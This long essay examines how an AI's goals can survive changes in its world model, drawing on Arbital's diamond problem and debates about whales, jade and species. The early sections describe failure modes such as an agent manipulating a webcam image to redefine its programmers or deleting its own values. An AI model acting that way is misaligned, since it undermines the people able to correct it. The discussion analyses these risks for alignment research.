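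Designers could also find diamond by description, much as Hibbard proposed. A program would search the agent's model for things made of six X's, six Y's and six Z's that share X's with four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The program would run again whenever the agent revised its model, so nobody would need to know in advance which category it would find. This example, from Arbital, shows how easily a description can decide a question of value. If the X's are electrons, the Y's protons and the Z's neutrons, requiring six of each excludes carbon-14, even if the designer never meant to decide which isotopes count.

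Identifying diamond by its effects requires less knowledge of physics. The designers would give the agent labelled pictures and tell it to value whatever causes the pictures of diamonds. But such a picture has many causes, including the light, the stone and the pressure that formed the stone underground, and the labels alone do not show which one to value. The page also describes a problem it calls "Christiano's hack". An agent advanced enough to think about distant superintelligences may suspect that one of them is simulating it. Those superintelligences could then make anything they chose the most probable cause of its pictures. Like AIXI-atomic, the agent would direct its efforts at a world outside the one its designers cared about.

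If descriptions and causes leave several candidates, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers rather than pursue a probability-weighted mixture, especially if the candidates call for different strategies. This is the only one of the four remedies that refers the carbon-14 question to someone who can decide it. But the agent must know who its programmers are, and "programmer" is also a concept in its old ontology. In Arbital's example, the agent's instructions describe programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the agent can find only quantum fields.

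The designers might define a programmer as whoever appears on a particular webcam, but this definition fails when they replace the webcam, and it gives the agent a reason to manipulate the image. A more general definition has to be matched to the agent's new physics, like any other concept. Arbital's most promising suggestion is to look for the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, since that description does not specify what they are made of. An error here would be worse than an error about diamond, because the agent would no longer recognize the people who could correct its other errors. The agent must also have no motive to influence the boundaries of its categories.

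According to Arbital, a limited system might avoid most of this problem. Its programmers can reconnect the goal to the changed model themselves if they can read each change quickly enough, or if most changes leave some levels of the model intact. This works only if the system changes slowly enough for people to keep up.

### Could the agent simply relearn the concept?

A commenter on the page objects that the difficulty arises only from writing goals by hand. A realistic agent would learn what a programmer is, and whatever process taught it the concept could reteach it under new physics. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust automatically as its beliefs about physics changed. The commenter argues that because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it, an approach that everyone agrees won't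 work for real goals. Six months later the commenter still considered this a serious concern, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently reached the same view. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it.

The history of chemistry supports the objection. Chemists did not lose track of carbon when physicists discovered the nucleus, because they still had the samples and experiments from which they had learned about it. The objection is also a good reason not to treat AIXI-atomic as a forecast of how a trained system will fail. Some later work on the diamond problem starts from training. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* describes a scenario in which relatively simple techniques produce an AI that makes lots of diamonds, though not necessarily as many as possible.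 The AI may kill everyone in this scenario, since the only question is whether it really pursues diamonds and not some unrelated stand-in.

Carbon-14 is a harder test. Suppose an agent learned "diamond" from ten thousand natural stones before anyone knew about isotopes. After it discovers neutrons, it can re-examine the stones and relearn the concept. "Six protons" fits every stone, but so does "six protons and six or seven neutrons", since the stones contain practically no carbon-14. The agent's learning method will select one of these rules, perhaps because it is simpler. That choice may be sensible, but the stones provide no evidence that the designers would agree with it.

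The agent could also learn from how people talk. Chemists call carbon-14 carbon, so it would probably conclude that a carbon-14 diamond is a diamond. But carbon-14 is radioactive, and if the designers wanted diamonds for jewellery, they might not want carbon-14 ones. Relearning can therefore handle much of the translation, but the agent cannot use the old examples to answer a question of value that arose after they were collected.

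A defender of learning can reply that the agent should learn from people's decisions as well as their words. A contributor to another Arbital discussion takes this position on AI safety problems in general. For example, people would reject plans with huge side effects, so the agent would learn to avoid them. The contributor regards which problems will be hard to learn as an empirical question, and points out that hand-coding has a poor record against learning. Framing a vague philosophical problem as a learning task also makes it precise.

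In reply, Yudkowsky worries that nobody will be able to settle the disagreement before it matters. A small system might appear to have learned a concept perfectly because it was tested on the same kind of problems it was trained on, and nobody had tested whether it could extend the concept to very different ones. The ten thousand stones are an example, since an agent could classify thousands more without ever meeting a carbon-14 diamond. To learn the designers' decision, it would have to ask them about isotopes or predict their answer to a question they had never considered. Yudkowsky does not oppose trying both approaches in parallel.

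### Rescuing the value of warmth

An agent that can rebind its values still needs a reason to do so. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, new theories about what things consist of should leave our values unchanged. It applies this general rule to people as well as machines, and compares it to the old requirement that a new theory in astronomy must still account for the sunrise. The rule is about how people ought to respond, and does not predict that they will.

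The page asks readers to imagine that people valued warmth for its own sake. They would want the outside world to be warm, just as they want their friends to be happy and not merely to seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is the kinetic energy of particles moving at random. Someone who pictures the particles, however fast they move, and feels no warmth might despair, concluding that the universe contains no heat and that our sense of warmth has been an illusion. Or they might decide that heat never had to be fundamental to be valuable, and that the moving particles are heat. On this view, if X turns out to consist of Y, Y by default inherits the value of X, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

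Both sides accept the same physics, so the despairing person isn't reporting a discovery when they say that there is really no such thing as heat. The page argues that they have added a value judgement, that only fundamental heat is worth caring about, much as AIXI-atomic cares only about fundamental carbon. Human feelings respond to the mind's built-in picture of the world, so a picture of tiny colliding balls unsurprisingly fails to trigger them. There was never a reason to expect basic physics to match the built-in picture, and someone who insists on a match is almost bound to be disappointed.

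The page advises people to imagine warmth whenever they picture the particles. They can also ask themselves what they would have valued if they had always known what heat was and nobody had told them to be upset about it.

Arbital holds that kinetic energy is the very thing people had been calling heat, not a substitute for it. It raises the question of substitutes when introducing a related theory, about what people would want if they knew more. If someone asks for orange juice and there is none in the refrigerator, should you bring lemonade? Kinetic energy differs from the lemonade because moving particles do everything that heat was supposed to do. Fast-moving molecules break the bonds that hold ice together, and collisions pass energy from hot objects to cold ones, so there is no reason to think that any further ingredient is missing.

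The page uses heat as its example partly because people can follow these steps. It also applies the rule to happiness, which seems to consist of neurons firing, and to moral responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every choice has physical causes. Nobody can trace those connections in the same detail. According to the page, the rule still applies, but the lemonade question is harder to dismiss here. Until someone shows how neurons make up happiness, a doubter can reasonably ask whether we have found happiness or only something that accompanies it.

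A commenter on the page argues instead that heat as we feel it is fundamental and kinetic energy is only a model, which is why theories of heat change while the feeling stays the same. This view would protect the value from any future change in physics. But it suits someone who values the sensation better than it suits the people in the example, who wanted the world outside them to be warm.

### Chilli peppers and caloric fluid

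Inheritance is harder to apply if X turns out to be two different things, as happened with jade. Suppose people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as a single kind of warmth. The fire's heat is kinetic energy, but a chilli feels hot because it contains the chemical capsaicin, which activates a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. On Arbital's account, people could decide that both kinds of warmth inherit the old value, or the discovery could change how they feel about chillies or fires.

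The default does not determine which response is right or, if both kinds keep their value, how much of one is worth how much of the other. It helps to ask why people cared about warmth, which they never had to specify under the old concept. Someone who wanted the outside world to be warm has little use for chillies, because they don't heat a room, while someone who wanted the sensation can value both heat and chillies.

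The page's next example involves a false theory. Scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Suppose people had believed this and concluded that caloric was what made warmth good. After learning that caloric did not exist, someone determined to rescue this value might look for the most similar thing in the new physics. The page's candidate is electricity, which would be an absurd thing to value for the sake of warmth. It would be better to return to the feelings people had about warmth before they heard of caloric, and attach those to kinetic energy.

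The rescue can be more or less absurd, depending on what the rescuer tries to match. A search for an invisible fluid that flows through solid objects might well find electricity. A method like de Blanc's, which compares predictions, would probably find kinetic energy, because it now explains the melting and warming that caloric used to explain. So matching by role could give the right answer here without anyone having to go back.

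The same approach can apply to religious ethics. Suppose someone believes that goodness is whatever God wants, and then stops believing in God. They could despair, base morality on the nearest thing to a god they can find, or go back to the feelings they had before they adopted the theory. According to Arbital, the last option would probably appeal most to someone who is still undecided. In Pärnpuu's example of how this might turn out, a Christian loses her faith but keeps helping the poor, now for the common good.

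An agent can return to an earlier attitude only if it had one before it adopted the false theory. Arbital describes imaginary aliens born with the feeling that whatever their Hive Queen commands is right, because she knows everything. When they discover that she does not, they have no earlier attitude to return to and must extend the one they have. They might obey queens who know a great deal, or try to build one who knows as much as possible. AIXI-atomic is in much the same position, because it had no feeling about diamonds before its counting rule. Its designers do have an earlier purpose, so they would have to return to that purpose on its behalf.

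It is less clear what to do with a moral theory that did not come from a factual mistake. Arbital's example is Alice, who believes in private property and then realises that her body constantly exchanges carbon and oxygen with the atmosphere. She could keep the theory and say she owns a changing collection of atoms, or she could start again from her basic feelings about ownership and reward. According to the page, she may well prefer to keep the theory, since it needs little change to fit the new physics.

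The page leaves open how much of people's explicit moral reasoning an AI should preserve when it works out what they would want if they knew more. Many explicit theories are incoherent or cruel, which is a reason to go back to simpler feelings. But babies are not born believing that all sapient beings have rights. The page notes that Christian theology helped produce opposition to slavery, partly through the belief that God had created all souls equal. Someone who discarded every moral conclusion that once depended on a belief they now think is false might lose some of the best ones.

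### Giving up is also consistent

A person confused about heat can resolve the confusion by valuing kinetic energy as they used to value warmth, or by ceasing to care about warmth at all. Arbital acknowledges that both outcomes are equally stable. Someone who values kinetic energy wants to keep valuing it, and someone who no longer cares about warmth has no wish to care about it again. Wanting to be consistent therefore gives the confused person no reason to choose one outcome over the other.

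The page appeals instead to intuitions the confused person already has, such as that it doesn't seem sensible to become an agent that values nothing, whatever happens. This is a strong argument against giving up every value that turns out to have an unexpected physical basis. It is a weaker defence of any particular value, because someone who stopped caring about warmth could still care about their friends.

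The appeal also depends on the listener still having some attachment to the old value. People cannot rewrite their own minds, so someone who has been talked out of valuing warmth still has the old feelings and may change their mind again. An AI that could edit itself might delete the value, and then no such appeal could persuade it to restore it. If its designers want it to rescue its values, they have to build in that disposition before it encounters the new physics.

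They would also have to choose a version of the rule, including how much explicit moral theory to keep. Arbital discusses letting one person see where a version leads and reject it if the result is horrifying. It then questions that test because the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people cared so little about a glorious death in battle.

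## Whales and jade: are categories discovered or decided?

Arbital's advice about warmth assumes that the word "heat" had always referred to kinetic energy. It is often less clear what an old word covered. For example, in December 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil.

The New York legislature passed a law to protect the public from contaminated oil. It required inspectors to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in the state, and set a penalty of $25 a barrel for anyone who failed to comply. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three barrels of uninspected whale oil, and James Maurice, a fish oil inspector, sued him for the penalty. Judd answered that the law did not apply to whale oil.

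Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture. Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and chemistry and a former US senator, testified for Judd that a whale was no more a fish than a man was, and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. The jury deliberated for 15 minutes and found for Maurice.

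Judd asked for a new trial. The legislature was by then considering a new fish oil bill, so Richard Riker, who had presided over the case, put off the decision. The new law required inspection only for oil from fish livers. Riker took this as implicitly confirming that the old law had covered whale oil, and refused the new trial. Maurice resigned because his job was now worth too little.

New Yorkers had valued clean oil. The duty to inspect whale oil remained after naturalists stopped classifying whales as fish, and ended only when legislators removed it. The jury could accept everything Mitchill said about whales and still think that the legislators had used "fish oil" as merchants did. (Courts can keep legal and biological categories separate, as a California court later did when it let bees count as fish.) But if Mitchill was right about the word "fish" itself, everyone who had called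 a whale a fish was mistaken. In the 1970s, philosophers developed a theory of language that would support Mitchill.

### Words tied to samples

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued against a view many philosophers once held, that a word such as "gold" gets its meaning from a description, perhaps "yellow metal", that every competent speaker knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* reports one of Kripke's examples, in which gold is really blue and an optical illusion has always made it look yellow. People who found this out would say they had been wrong about the colour of gold, which would make no sense if "gold" meant a yellow metal. Putnam added that people can talk about kinds they cannot recognise. Someone who can't tell aluminium from molybdenum can still use "aluminium" to refer to aluminium, by relying on experts who know the difference.

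Kripke and Putnam proposed that speakers attach such words to samples. Someone points to some stuff and names it, and other people pick up the word. The word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as all or most of the samples. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he labelled XYZ. He held that this liquid would not be water. People who knew no chemistry could not have told the two liquids apart, but their word "water" already referred only to H₂O, as chemists later discovered.

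The same reasoning seems to apply to whales. If people gave "fish" its meaning by pointing at animals like cod and herring, and whales turn out to have a different nature, then whales were never fish. Even if the original samples included a few whales, they would be excluded as exceptions.

A theory like this would help keep an AI's values stable. Designers would need only some diamonds, not a correct account of diamond, and the agent could replace its physics without changing what it valued. Philosophers welcomed the theory for a similar reason. It seemed to guarantee that scientists with very different theories could still be talking about the same things, as Joseph LaPorte explains in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*.

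That guarantee depends on what counts as the same nature, and Kripke and Putnam disagree about that. Ian Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same as Kripke's*, sums up the difference as essence for Kripke and interest for Putnam. Putnam said that two liquids are the same if they "agree in important physical properties", and that importance depends on people's interests. He wrote that whether iron made of a single isotope is the same substance as ordinary iron may also depend on our interests, and added that Kripke hates this sort of talk. On Putnam's view, samples of diamond alone would not settle the carbon-14 question.

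Hacking's own example is aqua regia, a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid that dissolves gold, which neither acid can do alone. A strict believer in essences would deny that it is a natural kind, because it is a mixture whose exact proportions don't matter. Alchemists prized it for almost a thousand years for dissolving gold, and by that standard mixtures in slightly different proportions were the same liquid.

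The two philosophers also disagree about kinds that turn out to be nothing like what people thought. Putnam suggested that cats might turn out to be robots. According to Hacking, Kripke held that such a discovery would only show that the things people had been calling cats were not cats, since cats are necessarily animals. An AI told to protect cats would keep protecting the robots if it followed Putnam, but would have nothing to protect if it followed Kripke.

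Fish raise another difficulty, because any sample belongs to many groups at once. A herring is a ray-finned fish, a vertebrate and an animal, and pointing at it does not show which group the speaker is naming. LaPorte thinks people can often solve this by adding a description, though nobody did so for "fish". When Henry Fairfield Osborn introduced the name *Tyrannosaurus rex* in 1905, he specified that it named the species of a particular fossil, so it could not refer to dinosaurs in general. This still leaves some room for argument, since biologists have rival definitions of a species.

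Most biologists now group animals by ancestry. The smallest branch of the tree of life that contains both herring and sharks also contains all land vertebrates and their descendants, including whales and people. An essay in *Inference* concludes from this that we are fish. If so, Mitchill was right that a whale is no more a fish than a man, since both are fish. A narrower branch, the ray-finned fishes, excludes whales, but it also excludes sharks. That whales are not fish is the standard example of a scientific discovery about a word, but it depends on which group people choose to call "fish".

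### Sharpening a vague word

LaPorte thinks this sort of choice is normal. He accepts that samples help determine what a word refers to, but argues that they often leave several candidates. Before scientists investigate a kind, the word for it is vague in ways that nobody has noticed. Investigation reveals the vagueness, and scientists then refine the word. On this view, scientists made "whales are mammals, not fish" true by giving its words sharper meanings, rather than discovering that it had been true all along.

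Neil Levy (2004), in a review of *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, illustrates this with the monotremes, a group that includes the platypus. Monotremes produce milk but lay eggs. Until zoologists encountered them, nobody had had to decide whether an animal could lay eggs and still be a mammal. Zoologists could have excluded monotremes because of the eggs or because of their evolutionary history. They could also have decided that "mammal" did not name a natural kind, as they did with "algae". Earlier usage of the word "mammal" did not make any of these decisions the correct one.

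The facts still limit what scientists can decide. Scientists could say that whales were fish, that whales were not fish, or that "fish" was not a natural kind, but they could not rightly call whales rodents. LaPorte also sees refinement as progress because it replaces sentences that were neither clearly true nor clearly false with clearly true ones.

Refusing to refine a word can have strange results. The philosopher John Dupré, reviewing LaPorte's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of "species" after Darwin. People had assumed that a species included all the relatives of its members. If biologists had kept that condition after accepting evolution, they would have had to conclude that there was only one species and that no species had ever evolved into another. They dropped the condition instead. Under the old condition, a law protecting endangered species would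 have protected nothing, because the only species was not endangered.

One way to test the rival views is to compare words whose users learned similar facts. If the words already had definite referents, speakers who learned what their samples were made of should have moved the words' boundaries to match. Gem dealers did this with "topaz" but not with "ruby". People first applied "topaz" only to yellow stones, then extended it to blue stones with basically the same structure when these were found. They kept "ruby" for red stones, although stones of other colours have the same structure.

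A defender of Kripke and Putnam can reply that "ruby" always meant a red stone, so their theory never covered the word. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to apply, because before the blue topaz appeared, nobody could have told from the samples alone that "topaz" and "ruby" were different sorts of words.

### Two stones called jade

Putnam used jade as an example of a word that covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. He thought Chinese speakers had always applied their word for jade to both without recognising a difference. If so, both minerals were among the samples from the beginning, and the theory can explain why the word covers both.

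LaPorte disputes this history. According to Levy, LaPorte argues that the Chinese had worked with nephrite for thousands of years before they met jadeite, and their craftsmen knew nephrite so well that they immediately recognised jadeite as a different mineral. They were in the same position as a traveller who discovers XYZ. If Putnam were right, they should have refused to call jadeite jade. Instead, after some debate and uncertainty, they extended the word to cover it. LaPorte concludes that either choice would have been permissible, and that we could equally decide that XYZ is water.

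Levy is not fully convinced. If the Chinese continued to distinguish the two minerals, calling both jade may mean no more than calling a koala a bear. Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues (2012) give this objection some support in *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle*. They write that the Chinese understood that the new stone differed from their traditional jade, and named its vivid green variety *feicui*, after the kingfisher.

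However, buyers treated jadeite as real jade. Hughes and colleagues report that fine jadeite is now the most sought-after jade in the Chinese community, and that most Chinese enthusiasts judge all jades, including nephrite, by the green of the best jadeite. Some traditionalists still feel that jadeite lacks nephrite's rich history. The comparison with koala "bears" seems too weak, since people don't judge bears by how closely they resemble koalas.

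A better objection to LaPorte is that the Chinese word may never have been limited to nephrite. Barnes, writing on the sources of ancient jade, says that *yu*, usually translated as "jade", traditionally meant beautiful stones fit for ritual objects and ornaments, and that various other rocks have also gone by that name. Hughes and colleagues add that the Chinese traditionally defined jade by its "virtues", such as a fine texture, toughness and a glossy lustre. When jadeite arrived from Burma after 1784, craftsmen could have called it *yu* without changing the word's meaning. In that case the Chinese made no decision about a word for a single mineral, and we can learn little from the example about what they would have done with XYZ.

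Hacking tells a different story about the European word. In the sixteenth century, Spaniards in the Americas learned that people there used a green stone to treat pains in the side and lower back. They named it *piedra de ijada*, or stone of the flank, which became "jade" in French and English. The stone was jadeite, and the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* reports that its sources had disappeared by the mid-seventeenth century. After Europeans had forgotten the material, they gave its name to the stone used in carvings arriving from China, which was mostly nephrite.

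The French chemist Damour analysed nephrite in 1846. Many more Chinese carvings reached Europe after British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing in 1860, and in 1863 Damour found that the intensely green ones were chemically different. Nephrite was a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while the green stone, which he named "jadeite", was a silicate of sodium and aluminium. In 1881 he discovered that Burmese jadeite and the original American stone were the same mineral.

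If the first samples settled what "jade" meant, the word referred to jadeite all along. The nephrite carvings that Europeans had admired for two centuries would never have been jade, and Damour would have invented the word "jadeite" for the only real jade there was. Hardly anyone would accept these conclusions. Kripke allowed that a name can shift from one real thing to another, and Hacking thinks the history of "jade" is a good example. But if later usage can change what a word refers to, the original samples cannot guarantee that its meaning stays fixed.

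It is also hard to find a single act of naming to start from. Hacking traces the name "nephrite" to the Swedish geologist Cronstedt in 1758, but the American Museum of Natural History credits Werner in 1780. Liu, Hughes and colleagues argue in *Broken Bangle* that both modern names rest on mistakes. For example, they say that what Damour called a new mineral was a rock the Chinese already knew as *fei cui*.

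Damour found that the stones called jade were two different minerals. Carvers and buyers went on treating both as jade and valuing both, though no authority told them to. Mineralogists had new names to use when the difference mattered.

Before the 1860s, "jade" seemed a good example of a natural-kind word, but afterwards it covered two kinds, which still poses a problem for philosophers. One solution is to distinguish scientific natural kinds from common ones. Jadeite is a scientific kind, whose members share a structure. Jade is a common kind, which people use in everyday explanations and predictions, such as that a stone will be tough enough to carve finely. A common kind is still more than a list of visible features. If a factory made a new material with the colour, lustre and hardness of jade, people would not automatically agree that it was jade. The distinction fits how people use the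 word, but it does not determine which new materials they should accept as jade.

### Fish in everyday life

In *Are Whales Fish?*, Dupré argues that neither "whale" nor "fish" is really a scientific term, and that philosophers and schoolteachers have confused everyday words with scientific ones. Dolphins are too small to be whales in the ordinary sense, but they are more closely related to toothed whales than baleen whales are. The everyday category of whales therefore makes no biological sense.

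Dictionaries define a fish as a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills. But some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than their surroundings, and one lungfish gets only a tenth of its oxygen through its gills. Dupré doubts that the lungfish would stop being a fish if its gills eventually disappeared. The definition looks to him like an attempt to make an everyday intuition sound scientific.

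Everyday categories have their own purposes. Cooks group onions together because they flavour stews, although biologists have found no good reason to do so. The word "mammal" entered ordinary speech from zoology, so it makes sense to let zoologists say what mammals have in common. "Fish" did not come from zoology, and Dupré sees no reason why learning that whales are mammals should show that they are not fish, so children could learn that whales are mammalian fish.

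Dupré used to argue that whales are fish, but has changed his mind. Nearly all educated speakers now refuse to call a whale a fish, and he thinks this is enough to make them right. In his view, whales really were fish, and they stopped being fish when people changed the meaning of "fish" in a misguided response to new knowledge about whales. He and LaPorte therefore agree that scientists did not discover the boundary. But LaPorte thinks refining a word is progress, while Dupré doubts that people generally gain anything by matching their categories to evolutionary history.

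In his review of LaPorte, Dupré points out that experts persuaded the public to change how it used "fish" but did not encourage it to change how it used "jade". He finds no consistent policy behind the two outcomes. Henry Taylor (2019) argues that both biologists and ordinary people should abandon the category of fish. He thinks that how to classify things depends on the interests at stake, so he rejects the idea that the question of whether whales are fish sets scientific usage against everyday usage.

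### Are dolphins fish?

Bloggers interested in AI have had a similar argument. Scott Alexander argued in a 2014 essay that people make categories to serve their purposes, so the ancient Hebrews were not mistaken if they used one word for sea creatures, including whales. Nate Soares of MIRI later made a similar case that when a child calls a whale a fish, an adult who corrects the child by bringing up the whale's hairy ancestors is the one in the wrong.

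Zack M. Davis, a critic of Alexander's view, answered Soares in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*. Davis grants that in most everyday situations people do not directly care which animals are related, but argues that ancestry helps predict many things they do care about. Dolphins and tuna have similar shapes because both evolved to swim fast, but the resemblance is a poor guide to the rest of their bodies, and an aquarium keeper who relied on it might let a dolphin drown. Someone who knows that dolphins descend from land mammals can infer that they have lungs, produce milk and are warm-blooded.

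This gives people a reason to care about ancestry even if their purposes have nothing to do with zoology, and Dupré's remark that whales are mammals doesn't fully answer the argument. A child who is told that whales are "mammalian fish" can tell that they have lungs, but only because someone added the scientific category. Still, Davis's argument does not show that ancestry should determine what the everyday word means. People call meat-eating animals carnivores, and biologists also have an order of mammals named Carnivora. The giant panda belongs to that order but eats mainly bamboo, and the two categories coexist without much trouble.

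Which similarities matter depends on what someone has to predict. An oil inspector might expect whale oil and cod oil to go bad in similar ways, whatever the animals' ancestors were, while a vet has to know that whales have lungs. Alexander's position accommodates both, but Davis is right that having a purpose does not make every boundary equally good. The members of a category still have to resemble one another in ways that serve that purpose.

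### Protecting fish and acquiring jade

These philosophers' theories suggest different ways to interpret old instructions, although none of the philosophers was writing about an AI's goals. Suppose someone orders an AI to protect fish and acquire jade, and the AI keeps following these orders as biology and mineralogy change.

Following Kripke, the AI would defer to science about the nature of its samples, which would protect it from fakes. In 2012, three of the gemmologists who wrote about the Guangzhou market bought white pebbles and a carving there, hoping that they were Chinese nephrite. Laboratory tests showed that the carving and two of the pebbles were nephrite but that several other pebbles were glass. The glass was less dense than nephrite and bent light less, with a refractive index of 1.508 against about 1.61. An AI that knew jade only by its appearance could have mistaken the glass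 for jade.

But the same rule would make the AI reject real jade. If its samples were nephrite, it would refuse jadeite from 1863 on, including the stones that Chinese buyers now value most. If it had learned the word from the sixteenth-century Spaniards, it would refuse nephrite. The rule would do worse with fish. An AI told to protect fish might stop protecting whales when naturalists decided they were mammals, and start again when biologists began to classify by ancestry. It would then also have to protect cattle and people as fish. If biologists took Taylor's advice and gave up the category, the AI would have no instruction left to follow.

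The AI could instead keep the old extension, the set of things the word applied to when the AI received the order. Whales would stay protected if people had been calling them fish. However, if LaPorte is right, the old extension may not have had a definite boundary. Mitchill and the oil merchants disagreed about whales in 1818, and Dupré quotes the eighteenth-century writer Oliver Goldsmith, who was willing to call limpets, tortoises and oysters fish. The rule also makes no allowance for people changing their minds about new cases. An AI serving a Chinese carver in 1700 might have had only nephrite on its list, and would have kept rejecting jadeite after the carver's successors came to love it.

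Dupré's view suggests asking what the instruction was for. This works well for the oil law, because buyers of whale oil also needed protection from contamination, and it supports the jury's verdict without requiring anyone to settle what a fish is. It would also let the AI distinguish people who want to protect fish for food from people who want to spare animals pain. The first group might be glad to have fewer whales eating the fish, while the second would have good reason to protect whales too.

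But an AI that looked only at purpose could go too far. Linseed oil can also be contaminated, but a fish oil inspector who fined people for selling it would be ignoring the law's words. Judd could reasonably complain if the penalty depended on a purpose the legislature had not written down. The inspector might also misjudge the purpose. After the trial, the legislature removed whale oil from the inspection law, so legislators evidently did not want inspectors to check every oil that might harm the public.

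Purposes can also be based on mistakes. The Spaniards named jade for its supposed power to relieve pains in the side. If one of them had ordered an AI to get some, and the AI had found that the stone didn't work, it might have brought a painkiller instead. That would help if the person still wanted pain relief, but by then they might simply like the stone. The AI could learn that their reason had changed only by asking them, not from the original purpose or the mineralogy.

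In New York, the jury decided what the old law had covered, and the legislature decided what inspectors should check from then on. An AI could similarly act on its best interpretation of an old instruction and, as Arbital recommends for doubtful cases, ask its designers how to continue. This would not prevent every bad result, since Judd still lost the case over a word whose meaning was in dispute. It also requires someone who can answer. Riker could wait because the legislature was already in session, but an AI might have to act before anyone replied.

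## How biologists work with rival definitions of species

Biologists have never agreed on what "species" means, and no official body has the authority to settle it for them. Kevin de Queiroz (2005), in *Ernst Mayr and the Modern Concept of Species*, cites a 1997 count of 24 named species concepts, or general definitions of what makes a group of organisms a species. Yet taxonomists still name species, and laws and databases still use the names.

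The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* discusses three prominent species concepts. The biological concept, which Ernst Mayr's work made a textbook standard, groups organisms that can interbreed and have fertile offspring. The phylogenetic concept groups organisms by ancestry. One version requires a fixed trait that sets the group apart, and another requires an ancestor that only the group's members share. The ecological concept groups organisms that occupy a distinct niche, or way of living in their environment.

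Biologists who agree on the facts about every individual New Mexico whiptail could still count no species, one or several, depending on which of these concepts they use. This lizard arose when two other whiptail species hybridised. All New Mexico whiptails are female, and their unfertilised eggs hatch into near copies of the mother. Since the lizards never interbreed, they form no species on a strict reading of Mayr's definition. They are one species under the ecological concept if they all live in much the same way. They are also one species if it is enough that biologists can tell them from other whiptails. Under a concept that requires members to share an ancestor that no other lizard shares, they may be several species if more than one hybrid founded the population.

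Some defenders of the interbreeding concept accept this result because they think sexual lineages have mattered much more in evolution. But asexual reproduction is the most common kind on Earth, so most organisms would not belong to any species. A law that protected only species would not cover the whiptail, even if few were left.

Defining species by interbreeding is also difficult for some animals that reproduce sexually. In a ring species, neighbouring populations around a geographic ring can interbreed, but populations from distant parts of it cannot. A biologist who tests only the distant populations will conclude that they are two species, but there is no place to divide them along the chain of neighbours that connects them.

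### What a species is and how to recognise one

De Queiroz thinks nearly all modern definitions share the idea that a species is a metapopulation (a set of connected populations) that continues through time as a lineage and evolves separately from others. The definitions differ on what further property the lineage needs before it counts as a species, and de Queiroz argues that it needs none. His definition leaves out infertile hybrids, distinctive traits and separate niches, but he still counts them as good evidence that two lineages have separated.

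Suppose a river divides a population of frogs. The frogs on the two banks may come to differ in colour and mating call, and may eventually be unable to produce fertile young together. These changes can happen in any order. Everyone counts one species before the first change and two after the last. In between is what de Queiroz calls a gray zone, where biologists disagree because they require different changes before counting two species. In de Queiroz's view, insisting on one of these changes is like refusing to call a living thing an organism until it is sexually mature.

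The proposal turns some arguments about definitions into arguments about evidence, which more data might settle. But it does not explain when one lineage has become two. If a few frogs still swim across each year, a biologist has to decide how many crossings are too many for the populations to count as separate lineages, and will probably have to consider fertility, traits or niches. Conix (2022), in *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, reports this objection from two critics, who argue that such a broad definition only moves the problem to the choice of tests. De Queiroz also leaves the whiptail's status open. Asexual organisms may not form metapopulations, in which case they do not form species, or something other than interbreeding, such as natural selection, may hold them together.

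Conix thinks the framework still helps, because taxonomists who accept the general idea can move on to testing particular lineages. It is less clear how many accept it. Many papers claim a consensus, but a survey published in 2017 found that biologists still preferred a wide variety of concepts. Those who do agree must still choose a standard of evidence. Some think a lineage may be evolving independently even if only one of many tests indicates it. A taxonomist who accepts one test as enough will recognise more species than a colleague who requires several, even if they use the same data and concept.

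### Lineages, clusters and several kinds of species

Philosophers have also asked what sort of thing a species is. In the 1970s, Michael Ghiselin and David Hull argued that a species is an individual, much as a single animal is. Copper is a kind, because a piece of copper could exist anywhere at any time. But the generations of a species have to be connected, because natural selection can make a trait common only if parents pass it on. A whiptail is therefore part of its species in roughly the way a cell is part of a body. An identical lizard that evolved on another planet would not belong to the species, and a child born without the capacity for reason or language is still human.

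This view would suit a law that protects a species while it evolves, since a lineage can change all its traits and still be the same lineage. However, people also use species to make predictions, and descent alone does not explain why zebras have stripes. Michael Devitt raised this problem for a related theory, on which descent is the essence of a species. He argued that the explanation must include something inside the animals, and so the essence must too. One reply is that zebras inherit a developmental mechanism that produces stripes, but that this mechanism does not define them, because some zebras lack it and cats have it too. The reply is convincing about which animals count as zebras, but it means that people who value zebras for their stripes value something the species could lose.

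Richard Boyd's theory starts from the predictions we can make by knowing an organism's species. He describes a species as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of causal mechanisms such as interbreeding and shared development. No single property is essential, so a dog can have three legs, but if we know that an animal is a dog, we can still predict that it probably has four.

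Boyd's theory works less well for deciding which organisms belong to the same species. A caterpillar looks nothing like the butterfly it becomes, and populations of one species may live in quite different conditions. Biologists count such organisms as one species because they are related, but Boyd makes similarity the final test. Ghiselin and Hull's view is closer to how taxonomists work on this point.

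Pluralists conclude that several species concepts are legitimate. In Marc Ephraim Ereshefsky's version, all species are lineages, but interbreeding, ancestry and natural selection produce different types of lineage. The whiptail could then be an ecological species without being an interbreeding one. Philip Kitcher also accepts species based on structural similarities, and Dupré goes further by allowing groupings that matter to cooks.

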